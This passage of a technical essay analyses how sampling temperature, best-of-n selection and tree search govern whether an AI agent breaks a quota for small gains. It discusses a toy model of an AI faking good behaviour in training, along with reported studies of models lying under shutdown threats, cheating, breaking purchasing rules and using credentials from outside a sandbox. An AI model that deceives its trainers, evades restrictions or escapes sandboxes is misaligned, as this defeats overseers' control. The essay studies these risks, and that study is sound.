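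Temperatures for tokens and for responses aren't on the same scale either. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a simple case where a response consists of $m$ independent symbols and its reward is the average of theirs. A temperature of $\tau$ on whole responses has the same effect as a temperature of $m\tau$ on each symbol. For a response of 100 symbols, a temperature of 0.01 on the whole response is equivalent to a temperature of 1 on each symbol. Real language models don't meet either assumption, so no such conversion is available for them.

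An agent can therefore act with almost no randomness even at a sampling temperature of 1. If the logits of two tokens differ by 10, the more likely one appears 99.995% of the time. A model might also word its reasoning differently on every run and still reach the same decision. To find the effective temperature, engineers have to vary the gain and observe the choices, as Helzner did.

### Values learned at one temperature and used at another

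A 2025 LessWrong post proposed that changing the temperature during training might counter deception. The concern is an AI that cares only about what happens after its release and behaves well in training so that developers will release it with its values intact. In the post's model, the AI first learns the value of each situation through tree search, choosing actions by softmax at temperature $\tau_1$. Developers then continue training but choose its actions at a higher temperature, $\tau_2$.

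The AI has two actions, and each leads the developers to release a different updated version of it. Let $D$ be how much more the AI values the better version. Measured from the value of the worse version, the AI expects to get

$$\frac{D}{1+e^{-D/\tau_1}}\quad\text{but on average gets}\quad\frac{D}{1+e^{-D/\tau_2}},$$

which is less, because the higher temperature makes it choose the better action less often. With $D=1$ and temperatures of 1 and 2, it expects 0.731 and gets 0.622. It is consistently too optimistic about its control over its successors. The post's author conjectures that further training would weaken such an AI's deceptive parts, while describing the result as a toy model that may not generalize.

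The two-action proof correctly shows that the AI's forecast is mistaken, but the claim that training would penalize the mistake remains a conjecture. The mistake is also tiny when little is at stake. If $D$ is 0.001 and the temperatures are 0.1 and 0.2, the AI overestimates by about 0.000001.

A commenter objected that the argument breaks down quickly if the learned values fit the first temperature only approximately. Ordinary training makes values accurate in situations it visits often and less accurate elsewhere. An AI could notice from its recent history that its actions had become more random, infer that the second phase had begun, and behave differently there. The author replied that the example tolerates an error of 0.1, since a forecast of 0.631 would still be above 0.622. That reply covers an error of limited size in one value, but it does not address the possibility of large errors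 in situations that the hotter phase reaches and the cooler one rarely did.

The commenter also doubted that the two temperatures could differ by much in a useful system. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 50-step plan right 99.9% of the time, so it completes the plan 95% of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers its success rate to 97% per step and 21% for the whole plan, whether the plan is honest or deceptive.

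### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a model generates $n$ candidate responses, a scorer rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, and the language model itself doesn't change. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities when no two responses have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh response scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

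$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

Only the order of the scores enters the formula. If the scorer is exact and ignoring the quota has any positive gain, a candidate that ignores it outranks every compliant one, so the system ignores the quota with probability $1-(1-\pi_0)^n$. A gain of 0.001 and a gain of 1 give the same result:

| Candidates n | Probability of ignoring the quota | KL divergence from the quota choice alone, in nats | Upper bound for any scorer, in nats |
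|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.20 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.03 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.71 | 5.91 |

If the gain is slightly negative, the system ignores the quota only when every candidate does, which has probability $10^{-48}$ with 16 candidates. The probability of ignoring the quota therefore jumps when the gain crosses zero, as it does for an exact maximizer, but the size of the jump depends on $n$. No response can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was before selection, a cap much like a quantilizer's.

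When circumvention is rare, best-of-n selection multiplies its odds by about $n$, and a KL-penalized policy multiplies them by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the utility gain and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Choosing the best of 16 therefore raises the odds about as much as a KL coefficient of 0.00036 does when the gain is 0.001, or a coefficient of 0.36 when the gain is 1.

The bound in the last column is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. To derive it, replace each score by its percentile $u$, which for the starting model is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ percentiles has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$. The divergence is then

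$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although researchers had long quoted it as exact. The expression can be too large because its derivation assumes that the $n$ candidates are all different. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as $n$ increases. The expression is close to exact when every response is so improbable that the candidates rarely include duplicates.

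A system can stay close to its starting model and still act on small gains, because the divergence doesn't measure the reward gained by moving away. Best-of-16 moves the quota choice by 0.03 nats whether the gain is a millionth or 1. With a gain of 0.001 and a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, that move would raise the expected reward by 0.000015 but incur a penalty of 0.0029, so the KL-penalized policy stays at 0.101% instead. Developers who report only that a system stays within a few nats of its starting model haven't shown how it weighs a gain of 0.001.

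The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds forward KL, which averages over the starting model's responses, by $n-1-\ln n$. At 1,000 candidates that is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 in the usual direction, because selection almost eliminates low-ranking responses.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes a method in which the size of the gain again affects the choice. The system draws $n$ candidates as before, then picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(R_i/\tau)$. As $\tau$ falls to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As $\tau$ grows, the pick becomes uniformly random, which restores the starting model. Ordinary best-of-n with a noisy scorer gives the same choice probabilities if the scorer's errors are independent draws from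 a Gumbel distribution with scale $\tau$, the kind of error from which economists derive the logit formula.

With 16 candidates and $\tau=0.001$, a gain of 0.001 raises the computing agent's rate of ignoring its quota from 0.1% to 0.25%. As the number of candidates grows, the rate approaches the KL-penalized figure of 0.27%. Unlike a KL penalty, a pool of 16 also caps the rate at 1.6% however large the gain, because usually no candidate in the pool ignores the quota.

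The paper proves that the divergence between soft best-of-n and the KL-penalized policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The guarantee is weak at low temperatures. With 1,000 candidates and rewards between 0 and 1, it ensures a divergence below 0.01 nats only when $\tau$ is at least 0.27. This bound covers the worst case, and the quota example converges much faster because its rewards barely differ.

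### When the scorer is wrong

So far the scorer has been exact. Real scorers make mistakes, and a larger $n$ gives the system more chances to find a response that the scorer overrates. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. They stored 512 responses per problem from each of three small language models and selected among them with two reward models. Choosing the best of 256 changed accuracy, in percentage points, as follows:

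| Language model | Weaker scorer | Better scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

Under the weaker scorer, the average score of the selected responses kept rising with $n$ even where accuracy fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, the best number of candidates was one. Since selection depends only on rank, a scorer's slight preference for an irrelevant feature can decide which of several otherwise nearly tied responses is chosen.

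An artificial test by the same researchers resembles the quota problem more closely. The starting policy chose one of sixteen ordinary actions 96% of the time and one of eight poor actions the other 4%. The scorer overrated each poor action by 0.65. Selecting the best of 8 samples raised the true value by 0.071, but selecting the best of 256 lowered it by 0.388, because 256 samples almost always include a poor action.

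To choose $n$ safely, Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the true value of each possible $n$ from logged results, and use more than one candidate only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker scorer, picking the $n$ with the highest estimate did harm in 73% of trials, and using the confidence bound reduced that to 14%. The method guards only against losses in what the developers measure, so if they log only finished jobs, a rise in quota violations would count as a small improvement.

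Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, the true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases, so developers can search for the turning point, if there is one. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the link between score and true reward for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

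The tuning method first converts each response's score to a percentile, which depends on how many responses score below it. If ignoring the quota ranks highest, it gets the same percentile whether the gain is a millionth or 1. Softening the choice between percentiles limits the harm from exaggerated scores, but the percentiles still don't distinguish a trivial gain from a large one.

Whether best-of-n is a good method depends partly on how researchers treat the size of gains. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) concludes that it can be suboptimal in general and proposes a more pessimistic algorithm. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that expected true reward may not be meaningful in many practical settings. They use win rate, how often a response beats another in a direct comparison, and prove that earlier approaches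 are suboptimal by that standard. If the higher-scoring response always wins, a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 1. Beirami and colleagues derive an upper limit of $n/(n+1)$ on the win rate, so the best of 16 can beat an ordinary response up to 94% of the time, even if its lead is always tiny.

### Tree search as a penalized policy

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and go, chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of possible moves, adds a new position at the end, estimates its value, and updates the estimates along the path. A neural network supplies a starting policy $\pi_0$. At each position, the search tries the action with the highest value of

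$$Q(a)+c\,\pi_0(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n_a},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value, $n_a$ the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ the total number of tries from that position, and $c$ a constant. The second term favors actions that the network likes and the search has neglected.

Engineers designed this formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that it nearly solves a problem of the kind used in reward training. Each simulation goes to the action whose extra visit would most increase

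$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\beta_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \beta_N=\frac{c\sqrt N}{|A|+N},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of visits each action has received, with one extra visit added per action to avoid dividing by zero, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The penalty is forward KL, so the solution isn't a softmax but has the form that GX-Chen and colleagues give for that penalty, with $\beta_N$ as the coefficient.

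For the computing agent, with two actions, a starting rate of 0.1% and $c=1$, the exact solutions are:

| Simulations N | Penalty weight β_N | Probability of ignoring the quota at a gain of 0.001 | Gain needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.136 | 0.101% | 0.27 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.103% | 0.070 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 3.2% | 0.0020 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.0005 | 50% | 0.0010 |

The search's sensitivity to small gains grows slowly with the number of simulations. When that number is already large, quadrupling it halves the penalty weight, so a gain one-tenth the size needs about a hundred times as many simulations to have the same effect. With a gain of 0.01, the better action has an even chance of being chosen after about 40,000 simulations.

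By Grill and colleagues' formula, the weight decreases with $N$ only once the simulations outnumber the actions, although they describe it simply as decreasing with $N$. They tested budgets of 5 and 50 simulations on Atari games with up to 18 actions. With 18 actions and $c=1$, the weight is 0.097 at 5 simulations, peaks at 0.118 at 18, and falls to 0.104 at 50. Going from 5 to 50 simulations therefore improves the value estimates without making the choice of action more sensitive to differences between them. The older search rule UCT, which has no learned starting policy, follows a similar pattern with a different divergence.

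The table assumes accurate estimates of both values, which the search can get only by trying both actions. If both look equally good at first, the formula doesn't select an action with a starting probability of 0.1% until about 1,000 simulations have gone to the other one. For an action with a starting probability of one in a million, it takes about a million simulations. The time needed to discover a circumventing action is therefore inversely proportional to its probability under the starting policy, as it is when candidates are drawn at random.

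The agent's behavior also depends on how it turns visit counts into a move. *Planning and Learning Using Adaptive Entropy Tree Search* (Kozakowski, Pacek and Miłoś, 2021) explains that AlphaZero can play the most-visited action during evaluation. Under that rule, the computing agent would always comply when the gain was below the figure in the last column, and never above it. To collect varied training data, developers instead sample moves from the visit counts, sharpened by a separate temperature.

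Many versions of this search rescale values so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the tree includes failed jobs, worth 0, a gain of 0.001 stays close to 0.001, but if every outcome in the tree is worth either 0.990 or 0.991, rescaling turns the same gain into 1. With 10,000 simulations, the agent would ignore the quota 99% of the time instead of 0.11%.

The search method that Kozakowski and colleagues propose can also stop the size of a gain from affecting the choice, but in a different way. Earlier searches with an entropy bonus were very sensitive to the temperature, and the best setting varied between tasks and within a single game. Their method keeps adjusting the temperature to hold the average entropy across the tree at a target. If all the differences in value shrink to a tenth, the temperature also falls to a tenth, unless it reaches a fixed minimum.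 In a tree with only the quota choice and a target of 0.5 nats, the agent would take the better action 80% of the time for any gain large enough to keep the temperature above that minimum. In a larger tree, one small gain has little influence on the temperature, so it still changes the choice probabilities only slightly.

AlphaZero also trains its network to imitate its search results, and the improved network becomes the starting policy for the next search. This resets the reference policy, as some developers do in reward training. Grill and colleagues built a version that trains the network toward the exact solution instead of the visit counts. This version did much better than the original on *Ms. Pac-Man* with 5 simulations per move, when visit counts are very coarse, but the two performed roughly equally with 24 or more. If the computing agent were trained this way with 800 simulations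 per decision and accurate values, one round would raise its rate of ignoring the quota only from 0.100% to 0.103%, but about 240 rounds would raise it to 50%.

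## Whether more capable systems choose more sharply

Developers usually give a system more search or reward training to get better results, but this may also make its choices sharper. Greater capability can affect how a system decides whether to follow a restriction. For example, a more capable computing agent may estimate the gain from ignoring its quota more accurately, respond more strongly to a given gain, or find ways around the quota that a weaker agent would miss.

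As its estimates improve, an agent that takes whichever action looks better will ignore the quota more often if doing so has the higher expected utility, and less often if complying does. For example, if the true gain from ignoring the quota is −0.001 and the estimation error is normally distributed, reducing the error's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the rate at which the agent ignores the quota from 49.6% to 16%.

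Lowering the temperature can make an agent respond more strongly to a gain even if its estimate of the gain doesn't improve. An agent that knows the gain from ignoring the quota is exactly 0.001 is close to indifferent at a temperature of 0.1 and almost certain to ignore the quota at 0.0001.

Suppose the agent stays at a temperature of 0.1 but notices a way around the quota on only 2% of jobs, so it ignores the quota on 1% of all jobs. If a later version notices a way on 60% of jobs, it ignores the quota on 30%, and an engineer who counts violations will see a thirtyfold increase even though the temperature hasn't changed. Greater capability can also make compliance more attractive, because an agent that can finish 99.95% of its jobs within the quota can gain at most 0.0005 by going around it.

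### The case for sharper choice

Small gains become worth pursuing when deliberation takes fewer resources. In Ortega and colleagues' model of an agent that draws candidate actions at random, lowering the temperature from 0.001 to 0.0001 requires about 950 more candidates per job and raises expected utility by only 0.00096. The extra candidates are worth drawing only if each uses resources worth less than about one millionth of a finished job. Falling computing costs could bring an agent below that threshold. More search also makes choices more sensitive to small gains, since quadrupling an already large number of simulations in AlphaZero's formula halves the weight on the starting policy.

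Wei Dai argues that an AI that doesn't maximize, or come as close as it can, will lose a fair competition against one that does, such as economic competition between AIs with equal capabilities and resources. Dai would therefore prefer an alignment approach that keeps arg-max.

The size of this disadvantage depends on the temperature. With two actions, a softmax agent loses an average of

$$\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

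per decision compared with an exact maximizer, which is never more than about $0.28\tau$. At a temperature of 0.1 and a gain of 0.001, the loss is 0.0005 per job. If each agent's resources grow in proportion to its success rate, the exact maximizer will have 1.65 times as much as the softmax agent after 1,000 rounds and about 150 times as much after 10,000. Competition can therefore punish even this much softness, but only over many rounds, and only if no other difference between the agents matters more. A rival with 0.1% better hardware would more than make up for it.

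Selection also doesn't always favor agents that maximize their own expected reward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a population of copies of one agent. In each generation the environment rewards the same action for every copy, and only copies that took it reproduce. It rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of a reward, but a population of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share $q$ of the copies choose the task and each successful copy leaves $m$ offspring, long-run growth per generation is

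$$\log m + 0.8\log q + 0.2\log(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q=0.8$. Each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time, yet this population outgrows every other mixture.

The result depends on all the copies facing the same uncertainty. If each job succeeds or fails independently, a population that always takes the better action grows faster. An example of the shared risk in the model would be an inspection that removed every copy that had ignored its quota on a particular day. Even with shared risk, the best mixture differs from a softmax. Its probabilities depend on how often the environment rewards each action, and the task action gets probability zero in situations where people never reward it. Brennan and colleagues also analyze a policy that adds the two objectives with fixed weights and chooses by the logistic rule, which is softmax with two actions. As the task becomes more valuable,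 that policy chooses the task action almost every time, even where people never reward it.

Pressure toward coherence gives another reason to expect sharper choice. Suppose an agent has two equally good options, and a trader repeatedly offers to swap one for the other at a fee of 0.001. A softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 accepts 49.75% of the time, so it loses about half a finished job over 1,000 offers. An exact maximizer refuses every offer. Training could eliminate these losses by lowering the temperature or by making the agent reluctant to switch. An agent that keeps its current arrangement unless a change gains at least 0.01 would refuse every swap, and it would also ignore the gain of 0.001 from breaking a quota it already follows. Coherence requires an agent to avoid needless losses, which is a weaker requirement than taking every available gain.

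### The case against

Jacob Cannell argues that uncertainty about a plan's value grows exponentially with the planning horizon, partly because planners must approximate and partly because of physics. He favors softmax planners because an arg-max planner will then select plans whose value it has overestimated.

Compounding errors limit how far ahead even a very capable agent can plan. If an error doubles with every step of a plan, an initial error of one millionth grows to about 0.001 after ten steps. An agent with a tenth of that initial error can plan only about three steps further before its error is just as large. Small gains in the distant future may therefore stay hidden in noise. Noise is less likely to hide the gain from exceeding a quota on processor time, because the extra time helps within the same job.

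Choosing the plan with the highest estimate also tends to select for errors. If 1,000 plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.32 on average. Choosing among the same estimates by softmax doesn't correct this. When all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent has no prior reason to favor any plan, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet. When some are less reliable, the agent should move those estimates closer to what it expected beforehand and then choose the plan with the highest adjusted estimate. Randomness helps an agent explore while it is learning, but uncertainty alone gives it no reason to randomize its final choice. Cannell's argument therefore supports a prediction that choices will be noisy, and better estimates would reduce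 the noise.

Cannell adds that, whatever the utility function, planning over long horizons converges on empowerment, which means keeping the ability to bring about many different futures. Small mistakes in an AI's utility function would therefore fade instead of growing. But an agent that pursues empowerment also has a reason to remove restrictions such as an off switch or a spending limit, because they reduce what it can bring about later. Dai replied more generally that if softmax turns out to be the competitive choice rule, the original dilemma returns with softmax in place of arg-max.

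Alex Turner objects that a search over every possible plan will find the plans that exploit mistakes in the evaluator, the part of an agent that scores its plans. Designers must then protect the evaluator against the agent's own search, which wastes computation and violates the non-adversarial principle. Turner compares this to a child who cares only about how his mother would rate his behavior. As the child gets smarter, he finds ways to earn high ratings that have nothing to do with behaving well. A sensible agent would avoid whole regions of possible plans and decide what to think about next and for how long. Turner reports considering at most three plans in most planning sessions.

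Dai answered that an agent that picks the best of the plans it considers still performs arg-max, only over a smaller set, and may still find a harmful plan there. Dai argued that people search only a little, yet some fall for scams or invent destructive ideologies, and that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts, and that calling reflective planning "restricted argmax" obscures how it works. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts may be more common than assumed in the original argument.

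In the quota example, if 0.1% of the plans an agent generates ignore the quota, an agent that takes the best of three plans ignores it 0.3% of the time, and one that takes the best of 1,000 ignores it 63% of the time. Turner's planner is safer because it seldom thinks of ignoring the quota, even though it responds to small gains as sharply as any maximizer. Its safety as it becomes more capable depends on whether its habits of thought make such plans rarer as fast as the number of plans it considers grows.

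*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimizers are hard to build. It describes a language model as a dynamical system that moves through an enormous space of possible states. Almost no such systems optimize a fixed objective, so making one that does should take considerable effort, and a broader range of abilities may make it harder. But developers do put considerable effort into reward training, and a system can act on a small gain in a type of decision it has practiced many times without optimizing one objective everywhere.

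### Precision estimates from games

Economists' methods seem to offer a direct test, since researchers can fit a precision to a language model's choices in a game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, did this for a bluffing game. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which claims by the opponent to challenge. They ran seven language models at a sampling temperature of 1, and could estimate a precision for five of them:

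| Model | Precision λ, per payoff point | Implied chance of choosing the better of two options when it is worth one point more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 63% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, has the highest fitted precision of the five in the table, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun advise against concluding that it chooses most sharply. The fits use a simplified payoff formula that doesn't match the game's actual payoffs, and a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicts new choices at least as well as quantal response does. When the researchers reworded the rules without changing the incentives, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. At GPT-4o-mini's fitted precision, an increase that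 large would require a payoff change of about 2.8 points.

Their results for a repeated prisoner's dilemma show that a fitted precision can be very misleading. The estimates were practically zero, which would mean that the models chose at random, but the models cooperated in roughly nine rounds out of ten. Their behavior was very consistent, though it differed from what would be predicted from the payoff formula.

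Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 trials of each. They model choice with a precision equal to the average depth of reasoning about the other player multiplied by a factor for the game's context. GPT-o1 had an estimated depth of 4.7 in a competitive game but 0.14 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in the same competitive game and 4.2 in a cooperative one. The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 scored higher than the 405-billion-parameter version in the competitive game. The researchers conclude that scale alone doesn't determine performance.

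The competitive game also had high-stakes and low-stakes versions. Estimated depth of strategic reasoning was higher with high stakes for 11 of the 22 models and lower for the other 11. These estimates leave out the context factor, so they aren't precisions, but they show no sign that models generally reason more strategically when more is at stake.

A study of deception offers somewhat better evidence of a link with capability. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose an action in a simple game and send the other player a message about it. No prompt asked for deception. The study compared a competitive game, in which a false message could help, with a cooperative game and one where every payoff was zero. It also tested what models did when the other player had already moved, so a false message could not help. Every model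 misrepresented its action in at least some conditions. Models generally did so more often when it could benefit them, and models that scored better on separate reasoning tests tended to deceive more often. Better reasoners may respond more strongly to incentives, or they may notice more often that a lie would help. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it varied whether deception could help, but not how much.

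### Coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of maximization in the stated preferences of language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a statistical model, much like economists' probit model, in which each outcome has an average utility plus normally distributed noise.

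Several measures improved with scale, or with scores on a general knowledge test. Larger models gave more confident and consistent answers. They were less likely to prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. The largest models produced such cycles in less than 1% of triples, compared with a quarter for random answers. The utility a model assigned to a gamble also came closer to the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

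This is the best evidence that more capable models choose more sharply, though the models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models' more confident answers could come from less noise or from larger utility differences between outcomes, because choices reveal only the ratio of utility differences to noise. A coherent ranking also doesn't imply exact maximization, since a softmax agent can have perfectly ordered utilities at any temperature. Even the largest models often failed to name their top option.

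A stated preference may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

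Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the essay written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6% that includes an even split. The models could write better, because essays written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. Even a large difference in stated utility therefore had no detectable effect on essay quality. However, the models may have treated the funding as fictional, and choosing how well to write an essay is different from choosing whether to break a rule.

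### Whether errors become more systematic

Hägele and colleagues approached the question through mistakes. If capable models maximize the wrong objective, they should fail in the same way every time. If they are noisy, repeated attempts should fail in different ways. The researchers divided each model's error into two parts and defined incoherence as

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}},$$

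where bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the target and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even across attempts at the same science question, where those with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were equally or less coherent, though the trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple function. As the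 networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.04. Incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%, although the larger model's variance is less than half the small model's.

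Incoherence can also rise or fall when an agent becomes sharper. If the target is to comply with the quota and the agent ignores it with probability $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and incoherence is $1-p$. Lowering the temperature to 0.0001 brings incoherence close to 0 if the gain from ignoring the quota is 0.001, but close to 1 if the gain is −0.001. In the second case, nearly all the remaining error is variance because the agent hardly ever breaks the rule.

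The results are therefore good evidence that long tasks add noise, but much weaker evidence about the temperature of individual choices. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were specified properly. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, more capable models' errors would come mostly from pursuing it consistently. A utility function that omits the quota is one such objective. An agent that can try again can also reduce the noise. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent can average its deliberations before it acts, though it often can't undo and repeat an action.

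### Experiments that vary the payoff

A direct test would keep a restriction fixed and vary how much the model gains by breaking it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) comes closest. The researchers had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant under a rule that large purchases must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The prompt mentioned no fine, a fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, $4,800 with a "possible" audit, or $7,200 with a "likely" one. The researchers ran each combination 25 times.

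If $q$ is the chance of an audit and $F$ the fine, breaking the rule saves $2{,}400-qF$ dollars in expectation. This is positive under the small fine unless an audit is certain. Under the medium fine, it is positive if the model takes "possible" to mean a chance below 50% and negative if above. The gain there could be small, but we can't tell its size or sign. The fine and the audit risk also change together, and the uncertified suppliers offered better quality and faster delivery.

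The responses don't look like those of a softmax agent with fixed beliefs. Gemini 3 Flash followed a firmly worded rule every time when the prompt mentioned no fine or a large one, but only 34% of the time when the fine was small. Adding a penalty should never make a violation more attractive, unless the model had previously assumed a larger penalty. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a stated fine turns a prohibition into a price, as happened when day-care centers began to fine parents for late pickups. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the firmly worded rule every time, both with no fine and with the small one. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the twelve models, and benchmark scores didn't predict a model's compliance.

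Two other studies vary the stakes through the wording of the prompt, without assigning them a number. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2026) had three models choose a secret object in a game of twenty questions and checked whether they later denied it. All three followed the rules under a neutral prompt. When the prompt threatened shutdown for losing, Qwen-3-235B lied in 42% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar test of five models on three puzzles, including Wordle, that contained deliberate opportunities to cheat. The prompts ranged from a plain instruction to win to a warning that the model's existence depended on winning, but they affected cheating less than the researchers expected. A threat of shutdown may raise the stakes, but it also changes what the prompt is about.

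*BAITBENCH* (2026) varies the value of the honest route instead. It gives agents machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts, such as test examples that nearly duplicate the training data. Judges classified 57% of the final solutions as exploiting a shortcut. The rate fell as the datasets grew, and the researchers suggest that more data makes an honest solution easier to find. This fits the idea that agents cheat less when they gain less by it, but the benchmark doesn't measure the gain in each task, and larger datasets could affect behavior in other ways.

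None of these experiments isolates small gains. An almost exact maximizer would switch options when the gain changed from −0.001 to 0.001, and a few dozen trials could reveal the switch. But at a temperature of 0.1, a gain of 0.001 makes a system pick the better option 50.25% of the time instead of 50%, and researchers would need about 160,000 trials for that difference to reach two standard errors. They could use gains near 0.1 instead and extrapolate to smaller ones, but people's precision changed with the size of the payoff, and a language model's might too.

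### Fewer sandbox violations in a newer model

A newer model can be much less likely to circumvent restrictions than an earlier one. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is also better at finding software vulnerabilities, so it probably didn't improve by losing the skills needed to escape.

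The fall from 39% to 3.1% divides the odds by twenty, a change of 3.0 in log-odds. Very different changes inside the model could produce it:

| Assumption about using outside resources | Change that would explain the fall | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The gain, positive or negative, stays the same | The model's starting odds of doing it fall to a twentieth | Unchanged |
| The gain is negative and the starting odds are even | The model responds more sharply | Falls to about an eighth |
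| The gain is positive and the starting rate is 2% | The model responds more softly | Rises almost eightfold |

Training could also have changed the model's values, so that using outside credentials no longer produces a gain. A change in values or starting tendencies is the most natural explanation, because developers train models to respect such boundaries. Neither change would show how the model responds when some other violation does produce a small gain.

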